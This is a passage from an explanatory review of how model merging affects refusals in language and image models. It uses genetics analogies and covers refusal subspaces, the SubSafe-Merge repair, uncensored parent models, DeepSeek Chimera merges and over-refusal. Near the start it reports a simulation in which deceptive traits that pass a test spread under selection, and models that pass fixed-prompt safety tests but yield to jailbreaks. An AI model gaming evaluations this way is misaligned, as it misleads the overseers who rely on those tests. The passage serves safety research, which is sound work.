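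Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what can happen when a test measures the wrong thing. The simulated models are collections of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value. In one version, good and deceptive beliefs score equally well on the test, and neutral ones score lower. When 10% of the available beliefs were deceptive, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of those in the final population. Selection removed the neutral beliefs, and both high-scoring groups spread. Changing the strength of selection had little effect on the outcome.

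In later versions, Eicher let the test questions change over time and the evaluator improve. Deception fell significantly only when both changes were combined with mutation. The simulation contains no language models, and its result depends on assuming that many deceptive traits pass the test.

That assumption is realistic for refusals in at least one respect. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B looked safe on fixed prompts but not under a jailbreak attack. A search that scores only direct requests would give such a model nearly full marks and couldn't distinguish the model from a child that also resists attacks. The weakness would come from the base model, not from overfitting during the search. Adding jailbreak attempts to the fitness function would let the search select for resistance, provided that some candidates resist better than others.

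## Are refusals linked to other traits?

A search that scores models only on maths will still keep refusals if the weight changes behind maths ability and refusal tend to reach the child model together. Animal and plant breeders see the same effect. Geneticists have separate terms for its possible causes because each behaves differently under crossover.

### Linkage, pleiotropy and epistasis

How strongly two genes are linked depends on how often crossover separates them. The recombination rate $r$ is the share of egg or sperm cells in which this happens. It is close to 0 for neighbouring genes and 0.5 for genes that are far apart or on different chromosomes, which are inherited independently.

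Linked genes don't necessarily occur together in a population. To measure whether they do, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the frequencies of two gene variants, and $p_{AB}$ the frequency of chromosomes that carry both. The association is

$$D = p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B$$

and equals zero if the variants are independent. In the next generation, a share $1-r$ of the chromosomes comes through without an exchange between the two genes and carries both variants as often as before. In the remaining share $r$, the variants come from two different chromosomes and meet only by chance:

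$$p_{AB}' = (1-r)\,p_{AB} + r\,p_A\,p_B$$

Subtracting $p_A p_B$ from both sides gives $D' = (1-r)D$, so after $t$ generations

$$D_t = (1-r)^t D_0$$

This holds for a large, randomly mating population without selection. At $r = 0.5$ the association halves in every generation, and at $r = 0.01$ it takes 69 generations to halve.

*Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection Causes Chromosome-Wide Differentiation*, a study of wild fruit flies, applies the formula to two regions of a chromosome with $r = 0.0012$. Their association should halve in 577 generations, yet the flies still almost always carry the two regions together after millions of generations. The researchers conclude that selection must have favoured the combination. Selection can therefore maintain an association even if crossover keeps breaking it up.

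Pleiotropy means that one mutation affects several traits. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* compares it with an extreme case of linkage, in which two adjacent letters of DNA each affect a different trait. If each letter mutates with probability $10^{-8}$, both traits change at once with probability $10^{-16}$ in this case, but $10^{-8}$ if a single letter affects both. Crossover can also, in principle, separate two adjacent letters, but it can't split a single letter.

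Close linkage and pleiotropy are hard to tell apart from the offspring alone. *Distinct Genetic Architectures for Male and Female Inflorescence Traits of Maize* notes that they can't be distinguished using a family with only two parents, so the researchers compared 26 families. People who merge models have an easier task because they can change any weight by itself and test the result.

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* explains that this prevents us from predicting the combined effect of several mutations from their individual effects.

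### What crossover does to associated weights

Two weights can be associated across a population of models in much the same way. Models with a high value for one may usually have a high value for the other. How quickly crossover breaks up this association depends on the crossover operator. The table is for a large population with random pairing and no selection or mutation, where the two weights are $d$ places apart in a list of $m$ weights.

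| Operator | Chance of separating the two weights | Their correlation after one generation | Variance of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point crossover | $d/(m-1)$ | Falls by that share | Unchanged |
| Uniform crossover | 1/2 | Halves | Unchanged |
| Plain average | Undefined | Unchanged | Halves |

The genetic formula applies to one-point crossover, where the distance between two weights in the list determines $r$. M2N2's split points work similarly. In uniform crossover, position has no effect, so every pair of weights recombines like genes on different chromosomes.

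Averaging has no recombination rate, because the child doesn't inherit any weight whole from one parent. Averaging halves both the covariance between two weights and the variance of each, so their correlation stays the same. Repeated averaging makes the models more alike without separating one trait from another.

Even where the recombination rate depends on position, position means little within a layer because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Whole layers are more plausible units of linkage, because if a method gives each layer a single coefficient, all the weights in that layer reach the child in the same proportion. Most language-model merges also involve only one generation, so associations between traits have little time to decay.

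Pleiotropy and epistasis have closer counterparts in model weights. As in pleiotropy, where one mutation affects several traits, a change that training made for maths can also affect refusals, because nearly every weight takes part in nearly every answer. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* describes how, in living things, a mutation that affects more traits is more likely to harm at least one. The counterpart to epistasis arises because each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so the effect of changing one layer depends on what else has changed.

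### Where refusal sits in a model

If refusals depended on a few weights that did nothing else, a merge could copy or protect those weights without affecting other traits. Three well-known findings suggest that refusal is at least fairly concentrated.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reports that Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one direction that largely controls refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes afresh for every prompt. When they added activity along this direction, the models refused harmless requests, and weakening that activity made them refuse less.

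*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wei and colleagues (2024) that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety, while changing a random 3% has a negligible effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is 210 million, too many to be comparable to a single gene.

Qi and colleagues (2025) found that safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where the model starts to either refuse or comply. Ma and colleagues cite this as a reason a merged model can pass a test with fixed prompts and still fail under attack.

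These findings are compatible because very many weights across many layers can contribute to a single direction in the activations. Merging acts on the weights, so a simple pattern in the activations doesn't guarantee that a merge can treat refusal as one unit.

Later work suggests that refusal has several partly independent mechanisms. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing average activations. In every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions. They also found several directions that barely affected one another, and acting on more of them at once had a larger effect.

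Representing a request as harmful also seems to be separate from refusing it. *Minionese* cites work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model can represent a request as harmful while it complies. Similarly, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the internal representation of safety survived fine-tuning on harmless data, but the training disturbed the late feed-forward layers that turn it into a refusal. A merged model that answers harmful requests may therefore still represent them as harmful, which would help explain why small repairs can restore so many refusals.

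### How much task vectors overlap with refusal

Ma and colleagues tried to predict from the weights alone which parents would damage refusals. They subtracted an uncensored copy of each base model from the base. In each weight matrix, they then took the few directions that account for most of the difference. These directions form the refusal subspace $\mathcal{S}$. The overlap of a task vector $\tau$ is the share of its squared length that lies inside this subspace:

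$$\text{overlap}(\tau) = \frac{\lVert P_{\mathcal{S}}\,\tau \rVert^2}{\lVert \tau \rVert^2}$$

where $P_{\mathcal{S}}$ keeps only the part of $\tau$ inside $\mathcal{S}$.

The maths task vectors had an overlap of about 0.001 with the refusal subspace on Qwen, Llama and Mistral. On Qwen, parents trained on code, medicine, finance and law had the same overlap. The uncensored parents had an overlap of 0.99, but Ma and colleagues point out that this is partly because the subspace was built from the same kind of edit.

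The low overlaps are also close to what chance would produce. Ma and colleagues used eight directions per matrix in their main repairs. A random change to a matrix with 4,096 outputs would overlap with the subspace they span by $8/4{,}096$ on average, or about 0.002. An overlap of 0.001 therefore means that maths training has no special connection with these directions, not that it avoids them.

The measurement leads directly to a repair, which Ma and colleagues call SubSafe-Merge. It removes the overlapping part of each task vector before adding it to the base:

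$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\tau_i - P_{\mathcal{S}}\,\tau_i)$$

They tried it on merges with the uncensored parents, using a coefficient of 0.6. The table shows, in percent, attack success rates on 400 fixed prompts, attack success rates under a jailbreak attack on 50 of those prompts, and maths scores.

| Base | Fixed: base | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | Attack: base | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | Maths: plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
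|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.5 | 46.0 | 18.2 | 48 | 54 | 36 | 80 | 80 |
| Llama | 17.0 | 30.7 | 18.0 | 22 | 34 | 16 | 69 | 71 |
| Mistral | 48.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 50 | 68 | 66 | 49 | 49 |

On fixed prompts, all three children were about as safe as their bases again, and their maths scores barely changed. Under one attack, Qwen's child also looks safer than its base, but the difference is only six responses. Under another, both models gave harmful answers to 76% of the prompts.

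This was an easy test, however. If 99% of a task vector's squared length lies in the subspace, removing that part leaves about a tenth of its length, so the child is almost the base model. The uncensored parent had no extra maths skill to lose. A harder test would use a parent that has gained a useful skill and lost its refusals in the same way, to see whether the method can keep the skill while restoring refusals.

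### An uncensored parent with almost no overlap

Ma and colleagues also looked for cases where the method fails and found a clear one. The maker of another public Qwen model had removed its refusals by further training, not by editing the weights directly. On its own, that model gives harmful answers to 63% of the fixed prompts, but its task vector has an overlap of 0.001, the same as the maths parent's.

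Merging this parent into Qwen with a coefficient of 0.6 raised the attack success rate from 20% to 47% on fixed prompts and from 48% to 62% under attack. SubSafe-Merge had almost nothing to remove, so the rates only fell to 45% and 60%. The maths score was 79% with or without the repair. The parent's task vector was also short, only 12% as long as the difference that defines the refusal subspace. A small change in an unchecked direction did about as much damage as a large change along the known directions.

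The researchers then measured six public models derived from Qwen2.5-7B whose makers describe them as uncensored or as edited to refuse less. The attack success rates are for the models before any merging.

| Model | Overlap | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same maker and method as the reference copy | 0.99 | 61 |
| Second maker, version 2 | 0.32 | 68 |
| Third maker, version 1.0 | 0.29 | 67 |
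| Second maker, version 1 | 0.003 | 21 |
| Third maker, version 1.1 | 0.002 | 42 |
| Refusals removed by further training | 0.001 | 63 |

All three models with a high overlap were dangerous. Of the three with a low overlap, only one was about as safe as the base. A high overlap is therefore a good reason to reject a parent, but a low one is no evidence that the parent is safe.

Merging the model with an intermediate overlap of 0.32 into Qwen raised the attack success rate on fixed prompts to 62%, and the repair lowered it only to 42%. The effect was milder for a parent trained on ordinary instructions, which had an overlap of 0.034. The rate was 28% before the repair and 29% after it.

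Several changes to a model's weights can make it stop refusing, and the subspace from one uncensored copy captures only one of them. This fits Wollschläger and colleagues' finding of several refusal mechanisms, although they studied activations and Ma and colleagues studied weights.

### Why perpendicular changes can still interact

In a model with billions of weights, almost any two unrelated changes are nearly perpendicular. They can still interfere with each other, because the network doesn't respond to each change separately.

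Suppose that one weight, $u$, detects harmful requests, and a weight in a later layer, $v$, turns that signal into a refusal. The refusal score is $10uv$, and the model refuses if the score is at least 4. Both weights are 1 in the base model, so it scores 10. One parent lowers $u$ to 0.6 and the other lowers $v$ to 0.6, so each scores 6 and still refuses. Their task vectors are perpendicular because they change different weights. With both coefficients at 1, the child inherits both lower values and scores 3.6. As in the earlier example, the child doesn't refuse, although both parents do.

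This is a small example of epistasis, because the effect of lowering $v$ depends on $u$. Lowering $v$ causes a 4-point drop in the base but only a 2.4-point drop in the first parent.

Perpendicular changes can also add up when neither depends on the other. Springer and colleagues approximate the damage that a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ does to a safety behaviour as

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

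where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the behaviour is to each direction. For a merge that adds two task vectors at full strength, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau_1^{\top}F\tau_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau_2^{\top}F\tau_2 + \tau_1^{\top}F\tau_2$$

The last term is the interaction. Perpendicular vectors have $\tau_1^{\top}\tau_2 = 0$, but $\tau_1^{\top}F\tau_2$ can still be large if the behaviour is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For example, the task vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and their sum is (2, 0), which moves the first weight twice as far as either parent did. If refusals depend only on that weight, the damage is four times that of one parent, because damage grows with the square of the distance. This is twice the sum of the parents' damages.

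A bound in Song and Zheng's survey leads to the same conclusion for the plain average. The average's loss can exceed the mean loss of its two parents by at most

$$\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. For perpendicular task vectors, the squared distance between the parents is the sum of the two squared lengths. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the task vectors get longer, even if they stay perpendicular.

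Springer and colleagues mainly study the training of a single model. They argue that fine-tuning can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still bend towards them, because the slope it follows changes during training. Under their assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so twice as much training can do sixteen times as much damage. They call this inevitable only for models and tasks that meet their conditions, one of which is that the slope does bend towards the sensitive directions.

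Their experiments support the idea that sensitivity matters more than plain overlap. They fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and computed $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$ for each change in weights. When training changed all the weights, the score separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. It didn't clearly separate them for low-rank adapters, which is a serious limitation for merging because many parents are adapters.

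The activations of real models show the same kind of interaction. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the usual one, and suppressing either direction weakened the other in later layers. Choudhary and colleagues merged parent models whose task vectors were also nearly perpendicular, and the merged model lost most of their grading ability. The maths merges on Qwen and Llama show that perpendicular changes can also be combined without harm.

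### Refusing harmful requests and refusing too much

Refusal is most obviously linked to over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, which XSTest measures. In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, the child that refused jailbreak prompts most often also refused harmless prompts most often.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for the connection inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model five kinds of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and sometimes included sensitive content. The model may refuse even a harmless request, such as judging the sentiment of a violent question. The researchers compared the activations during these mistaken refusals with those during justified ones.

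The directions for justified refusals and over-refusals partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 in one middle layer. The direction for justified refusals was nearly the same for every task, while the one for over-refusals varied. When the researchers weakened the shared direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and over-refusals fell by less. A correction fitted to each task removed the over-refusals and did less damage to justified refusals.

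The two kinds of refusal share some mechanisms, but each also has its own, which looks like what geneticists call partial pleiotropy. If the same is true of the weights, making a merged model refuse more will usually make it somewhat more overcautious. Chhabra and colleagues' comparison of SafeMERGE and SPECTRA showed that the size of this effect depends on the change. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that, at any given level of over-refusal, their optimised direction produced more refusals of harmful requests than the usual direction.

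Maskey and colleagues studied only one model. Their classifier distinguished the two kinds of refusal perfectly from the first layer on, but they warn that it may have picked up only differences in wording between the two sets of prompts.

Models also decline to answer when they don't know something, and researchers disagree about whether this uses the same mechanism as safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that the two kinds of refusal share a dominant direction. Findings from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aaliyan (2026) that found different dominant directions. If the two share a mechanism, a parent trained to stop admitting ignorance could also weaken a child's safety refusals, but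 none of these studies merged models.

### Can safety be separated from skills?

Several of the repairs in earlier sections assume that safety has its own directions in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each raw model from its chat version and took the leading directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They also derived a second candidate from a model they had trained only on safe answers.

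The researchers first fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change inside the candidate subspace. Compared with using random directions, this made the maths training improve maths more and the harmful training produce more harmful answers. A subspace specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training, so they conclude that any change in these directions simply has a large effect.

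Then they mixed the two kinds of training data so that one example in five was harmful. On the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, this raised the maths score from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the candidate directions from the weight change lowered both scores. It reduced the maths gain more sharply than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness by about the same amount, so it was no use as a filter. They repeated the tests on single layers and found none where the maths gain could be separated from the harmfulness.

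A third test compared the changes directly. For the chat models, harmful training overlapped most with maths training. For the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between maths training and safety training. Harmful training and safety training did not have the largest overlap in either case, though one might expect them to act on the same directions with opposite signs.

Ma and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their refusal subspace overlapped with maths no more than expected by chance. The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Ma and colleagues used the narrow difference between a chat model and a copy with its refusals edited out. Ponkshe and colleagues' first subspace covers everything a model learns between pretraining and its chat version, including how to follow instructions. Even their second comes from training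 on whole answers, not only refusals. A particular edit to refusals can therefore be separable from maths even if safety training as a whole isn't.

Ma and colleagues also ran a control that supports this reading. When they changed the base Qwen only along the leading direction of their subspace, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 64%, but the maths score fell only from 80% to 79% and the general knowledge score from 74% to 73%. Refusals and skills are almost independent, at least along that direction. The parent that lost its refusals through further training shows that other directions matter too.

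Ponkshe and colleagues' finding also raises a question about SafeMERGE, which uses the difference between chat and raw weights to decide which matrices to repair. If the leading directions of that difference aren't specific to safety, the choice of matrices may matter less than the safe parent that the method blends in. But Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, and maths was the only skill they tested, so safety could still be separable from other skills in a more complicated way.

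Developers still assume that a partial separation is possible. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to keep safety training from disturbing other skills. The method estimates which directions matter for skills such as reasoning and coding, and repeats the estimate at regular intervals because the directions shift during training. If they shift enough to require this, a subspace measured once on the base model may be out of date for a parent that has trained for a long time.

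How well a trait separates from skills also depends on the method used to obtain its vector. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) modified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding vectors for traits such as flattery and making things up. Vectors computed from activations, without training, kept the general knowledge score within 0.15 points of the original and the maths score within 3.71. Some vectors from fine-tuned models did far more damage. Adding one to increase made-up answers lowered the maths score from 77.1% to 36.1%, and subtracting such a vector to reduce them lowered it to 0.3%, though a score that low may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. The general knowledge score fell by only about 4 points in the same test, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage to maths.

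## Merged language and vision models in public use

Researchers built most of the merges described so far to measure them. People who publish a merge for others to download usually have a different aim, and they may never have measured how often it refuses requests.

### How common merges are

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring how closely language models are related. Of these, 441,895 were tagged for text generation. Ma and colleagues write that there are tens of thousands of merges, which would be between 0.3% and 3% of the repository. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found merges considerably rarer than fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies.

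Merges were much more common in rankings. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open language models by their scores on tests of skills such as reasoning and general knowledge. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) draws on 2,934 leaderboard models with at least partial records of their ancestry, about 60% of which were fine-tuned or merged. Of the 143 models the researchers assembled for another experiment, 81 were merges, though that set may not be typical.

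People copy and merge the models at the top of a leaderboard of this kind, so it works much like a fitness function that scores only skills. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that merged language models are often more popular than their parents. They had 30% more influence, measured by downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models with the same parent. Merging may not be the cause, since people probably prefer to merge models that are already good. But if a popular merge has lost some of its refusals, the loss can reach many later models.

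All these counts depend on uploaders naming the parents. The *Atlas* paper found in March 2025 that fewer than 30% of models had a parent listed. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a way to identify missing parents from the weights. It samples each model's weights and calculates the mixing proportions at which the candidate parents' samples best add up to the child's. The paper checks the results against merges with public recipes. Anyone who recovers a recipe this way knows which parents to test for refusals, but still has to test the child.

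### What release pages report

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many merged models' pages report a safety test. The nearest evidence is about model documentation in general. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model and its limits. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. Models with declared relatives nearly always had a card, but a child model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's.

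Conditions of use can also disappear. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, 15% had different licences. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the terms. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts uses in this way.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card. The card includes a warning that safety properties don't automatically transfer to derived models, along with checkboxes for comparing the model with its base and testing whether safety got worse. For many merges, the base would be the wrong comparison. If the base is a raw pretrained model and one chat parent supplied all the refusals, even a child that has lost most of them will look safer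 than the base. Comparing the child with its safest parent would reveal the loss.

### DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera: R1's experts in V3's network

The German company TNG Technology Consulting released DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera in April 2025. It merges two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V3-0324 is a chat model that answers directly, while R1 writes out its reasoning before answering. Each has 671 billion weights, far more than any model in the merging experiments described so far. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late May, one hosting service was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with the merged model.

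Both parents are mixture-of-experts models. In 58 of their 61 layers, the feed-forward part consists of many separate blocks of weights called experts. A router picks 8 of 256 routed experts for each token, while a shared expert processes every token. For each block of weights $l$, the TNG team calculated

$$W_l^{\text{child}} = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,W_l^{\text{V3-0324}} + \lambda\,W_l^{\text{R1}} & \text{if } l \in \mathcal{S} \\ W_l^{\text{V3-0324}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

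where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of blocks to merge and $\lambda$ is R1's share. The base in this formula is V3-0324, a finished chat model and not the raw pretrained one. For the released Chimera, $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the routed experts and $\lambda$ is 1, so the child takes each block whole from one parent.

| Part of the network | What it does | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | Process the tokens that the router sends them | R1 |
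| Router | Picks eight experts for each token | V3-0324 |
| Shared experts | Process every token | V3-0324 |
| Attention layers | Relate tokens to one another | V3-0324 |
| First three layers, which have no experts | Process every token | V3-0324 |

R1 seems to contribute only one component, but that component is nearly the whole model. Klagges and colleagues give 37 billion as the number of weights active for each token. If the routed experts hold $E$ billion weights and everything else holds $R$, then

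$$E + R = 671, \qquad \tfrac{8}{256}E + R = 37$$

which gives $E \approx 654$. About 97% of the child's weights therefore come from R1.

In the merged model, V3-0324's router chooses among experts that were trained with a different router. This probably works because both parents descend from the same V3 model, so each R1 expert still does roughly what the router selects it for. Klagges and colleagues similarly suggest that the DeepSeek models lie in the same low-loss valley.

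### Gradual changes and a sudden switch

Before choosing this recipe, the team built merges with different values of $\lambda$, blending all the weights in one version and only the routed experts in the other. All of the merged models worked. The team measured reasoning by averaging each model's results on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the MT-Bench conversation questions. That score tended to improve smoothly as R1's share grew.

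R1 marks the end of its reasoning with a special tag, which V3-0324 doesn't produce. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced the tag, and those with a smaller share generally did not. A plain average, with a share of 0.5, is just below this threshold. Answer length also rose steeply around an even mix, though less so when the team merged only the experts.

The researchers started every answer with the tag that opens a reasoning trace, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have started reasoning on its own. TNG later acknowledged that the released Chimera used these tags inconsistently.

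Another experiment comes close to testing linkage. The team weighted the two parents equally but merged only the blocks that differed between them by more than a threshold, leaving the others as they were in V3-0324. As they raised the threshold, most of the shared experts dropped out of the merge, followed by the attention layers. Answers became steadily shorter, but the reasoning score held up until many of the routed experts had dropped out too. R1 has both long answers and good reasoning, but the team could partly separate these traits by choosing which components to merge. The released Chimera wrote about 40% fewer tokens than R1.

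Klagges and colleagues initially rated the Chimera's reasoning as about equal to R1's. The gap was wider on tests that TNG adopted later. On AIME 2025, the Chimera scored 58.3% and R1 scored 70.0%.

The paper does not include a test of harmful requests. Refusals might change smoothly with R1's share, as the reasoning score did, or abruptly at some point, as the tag did. If the change is abrupt, two merges with nearly identical recipes could differ greatly in safety. To find out, the team needed only to run a set of harmful prompts through the series of models it already had.

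### What TNG tells users about safety

TNG Technology Consulting's model card for its first release, *DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera*, contains no measurement of refusals. A second model, R1T2, followed in July 2025 with a third parent, R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of R1. The R1T2 card, *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera* on Hugging Face, describes the construction as more fine-grained but doesn't list which blocks came from which parent. It gives results for seven tests, none of which involves harmful requests. The table shows the results for three of these tests, in percent.

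| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | First Chimera | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Made-up content (Vectara), lower is better | 8.0 | 14.3 | 7.7 | Not given | 5.5 |

R1T2 scores within the range of its three parent models on maths and science, but it makes things up less often than any of them. Users therefore couldn't assume that its refusal rate fell between its parents' rates, even if TNG had published those.

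The card's closest thing to a refusal result is a remark that on SpeechMap, an independent project, R1T2 is "significantly more reserved" than the first Chimera but less so than R1-0528. The card gives no figures. SpeechMap's *xAI loses top spot on lab leaderboard to Mistral AI* explains that the project asks models to write contentious speech. Many people would consider such requests legitimate, so a more reserved model may just be more overcautious, and no better at refusing to help with fraud or violence.

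Reasoning can greatly affect such results. In the same update, Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it refused far more often and scored 62.6%. The Chimeras combine a parent that reasons before answering with one that doesn't, which is another reason to test them directly.

Evidence about the parent models is also mixed. V3-0324 was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original V3, according to SpeechMap data cited in China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). Microsoft writes in *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a page for its cloud customers, that it and outside researchers found R1 less aligned than other models, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It recommends running R1-0528 with a separate content filter. TNG's paper and model cards include no measurement of whether the Chimeras are closer to R1 or to V3-0324 in these respects.

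Both cards refer users to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* card for guidance on safe use. That card, which covers a version of R1 that Microsoft trained further, rules out medical and legal advice, safety-critical systems, high-stakes decisions and malicious use. It advises developers to filter content, monitor use and have people or automated checks review outputs in sensitive settings.

This advice is sensible for almost any open model, but Microsoft wrote it for MAI-DS-R1, which the company had further trained on 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where it had found bias. On 320 HarmBench prompts, MAI-DS-R1 was less harmful than the original R1. The Chimeras contain none of that training, so a user who follows TNG's link will find safety results that don't apply to the model they downloaded.

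TNG also recommends that users in the European Union check whether they comply with the EU's AI Act, or stop using the models there after 1 August 2025. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes R1T2 as "generally well-behaved and a nice persona to talk to", which is an impression from using the model, not a test result.

### Averaging in developers' own training

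Some developers merge models before the first release. The Olmo 3 team averaged two training runs of a reasoning model, and Klagges and colleagues cite Cohere's Command A as another example. The team behind Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, tried to shorten its answers by merging a model that reasons at length with one that reasons briefly. Training with a penalty on long answers produced a more efficient model than merging.

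Averages of this kind should weaken refusals less than many public merges do, provided that every run included the same safety training. A plain average fully preserves any change that all its parents share, even if the base is a raw pretrained model. Real runs won't make exactly the same safety change, but two that differ only in learning rate, as in Olmo 3, probably come closer than two trained on different data.

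If a developer instead trains separate specialists and only one of them sees the safety examples, averaging their weights dilutes the safety change, as in Kozodoi and colleagues' merge of five parent models. In either case, a published safety score for the finished model includes the effect of merging, but isolating that effect also requires the refusal rates of the separate runs.

### Image generators: safety inside and outside the weights

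Merging image models by hand became popular before most methods for merging language models existed. Abrantes and colleagues recount that the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and of free tools for it, let users blend fine-tuned versions until they liked the pictures. An image generator doesn't usually decline a request in words. Developers limit what it can draw in three main ways, and merging affects each differently.

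One safeguard for image generators is to remove a concept, such as nudity, from a trained generator by changing its weights. Another is to leave certain pictures out of the training data, so that the generator never learns to draw them well. A third is a separate filter that checks the prompt or the finished picture.

Removing a concept from an image generator by fine-tuning resembles a merge in which only one parent was trained to refuse. The original generator could draw the concept, and the removal is a task vector added to its weights. If a user averages the restricted model with another fine-tune of the original, the merged model keeps only half of that vector. A model whose training data was filtered to exclude the concept has no such vector to dilute. The risk in that case is that the other parent was trained on unfiltered pictures of the concept, and its task vector adds the concept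 to the merged model.

Half of the removal might be enough to suppress the concept in the merged model, or it might do almost nothing, and only an experiment can show which. Results for language models can't settle this, because refusing a request and being unable to generate an image of something may depend on quite different mechanisms.

The closest evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), which finds that suppressed concepts can re-emerge when someone fine-tunes a text-to-image model. The paper's solution is to train the safety change as a separate module and merge it with the module for the new task afterwards. This uses merging as a repair, much like adding a safety vector to a language model. The paper doesn't show whether a removed concept returns when a user averages the restricted generator with an unrestricted one. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators,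 but they measured how well the pictures matched their captions, not whether the merged model could draw anything that a developer had tried to remove from one of the original models.

A separate safety module also has a practical weakness, since someone who assembles an image generator from adapters can leave out the one for safety. The *Atlas* paper reports that users of image generators increasingly work with adapters, and finds them more common for newer versions of Stable Diffusion and for the generator Flux.

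External filters are widely used. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a classifier that detects explicit images. Such a filter has its own weights, so merging two image generators doesn't change it, and it applies the same rules to the merged model's images as to the original models' images. It might still make more mistakes if the merge produces a style that was rare in the filter's training data. Someone who downloads the merged weights can also run them without the filter. A test of the complete service wouldn't show what the generator can produce without it.

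### Refusals in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Developers often build one by connecting an image encoder to an existing chat model and training the combination on questions about pictures. The model's refusals can therefore be measured in the usual way, both on harmful text alone and on harmful requests that include an image.

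*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) measures how often several versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-tuned model, gave harmful answers and how often they refused harmless prompts. The table gives both as percentages. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers as harmful or not, and a keyword search counted refusals of the harmless prompts, which came from XSTest.

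| Model | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before vision training | 10.4 | Not applicable | 68.0 | Not applicable |
| After vision training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Vision and safety training together | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Vision training, then safety training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

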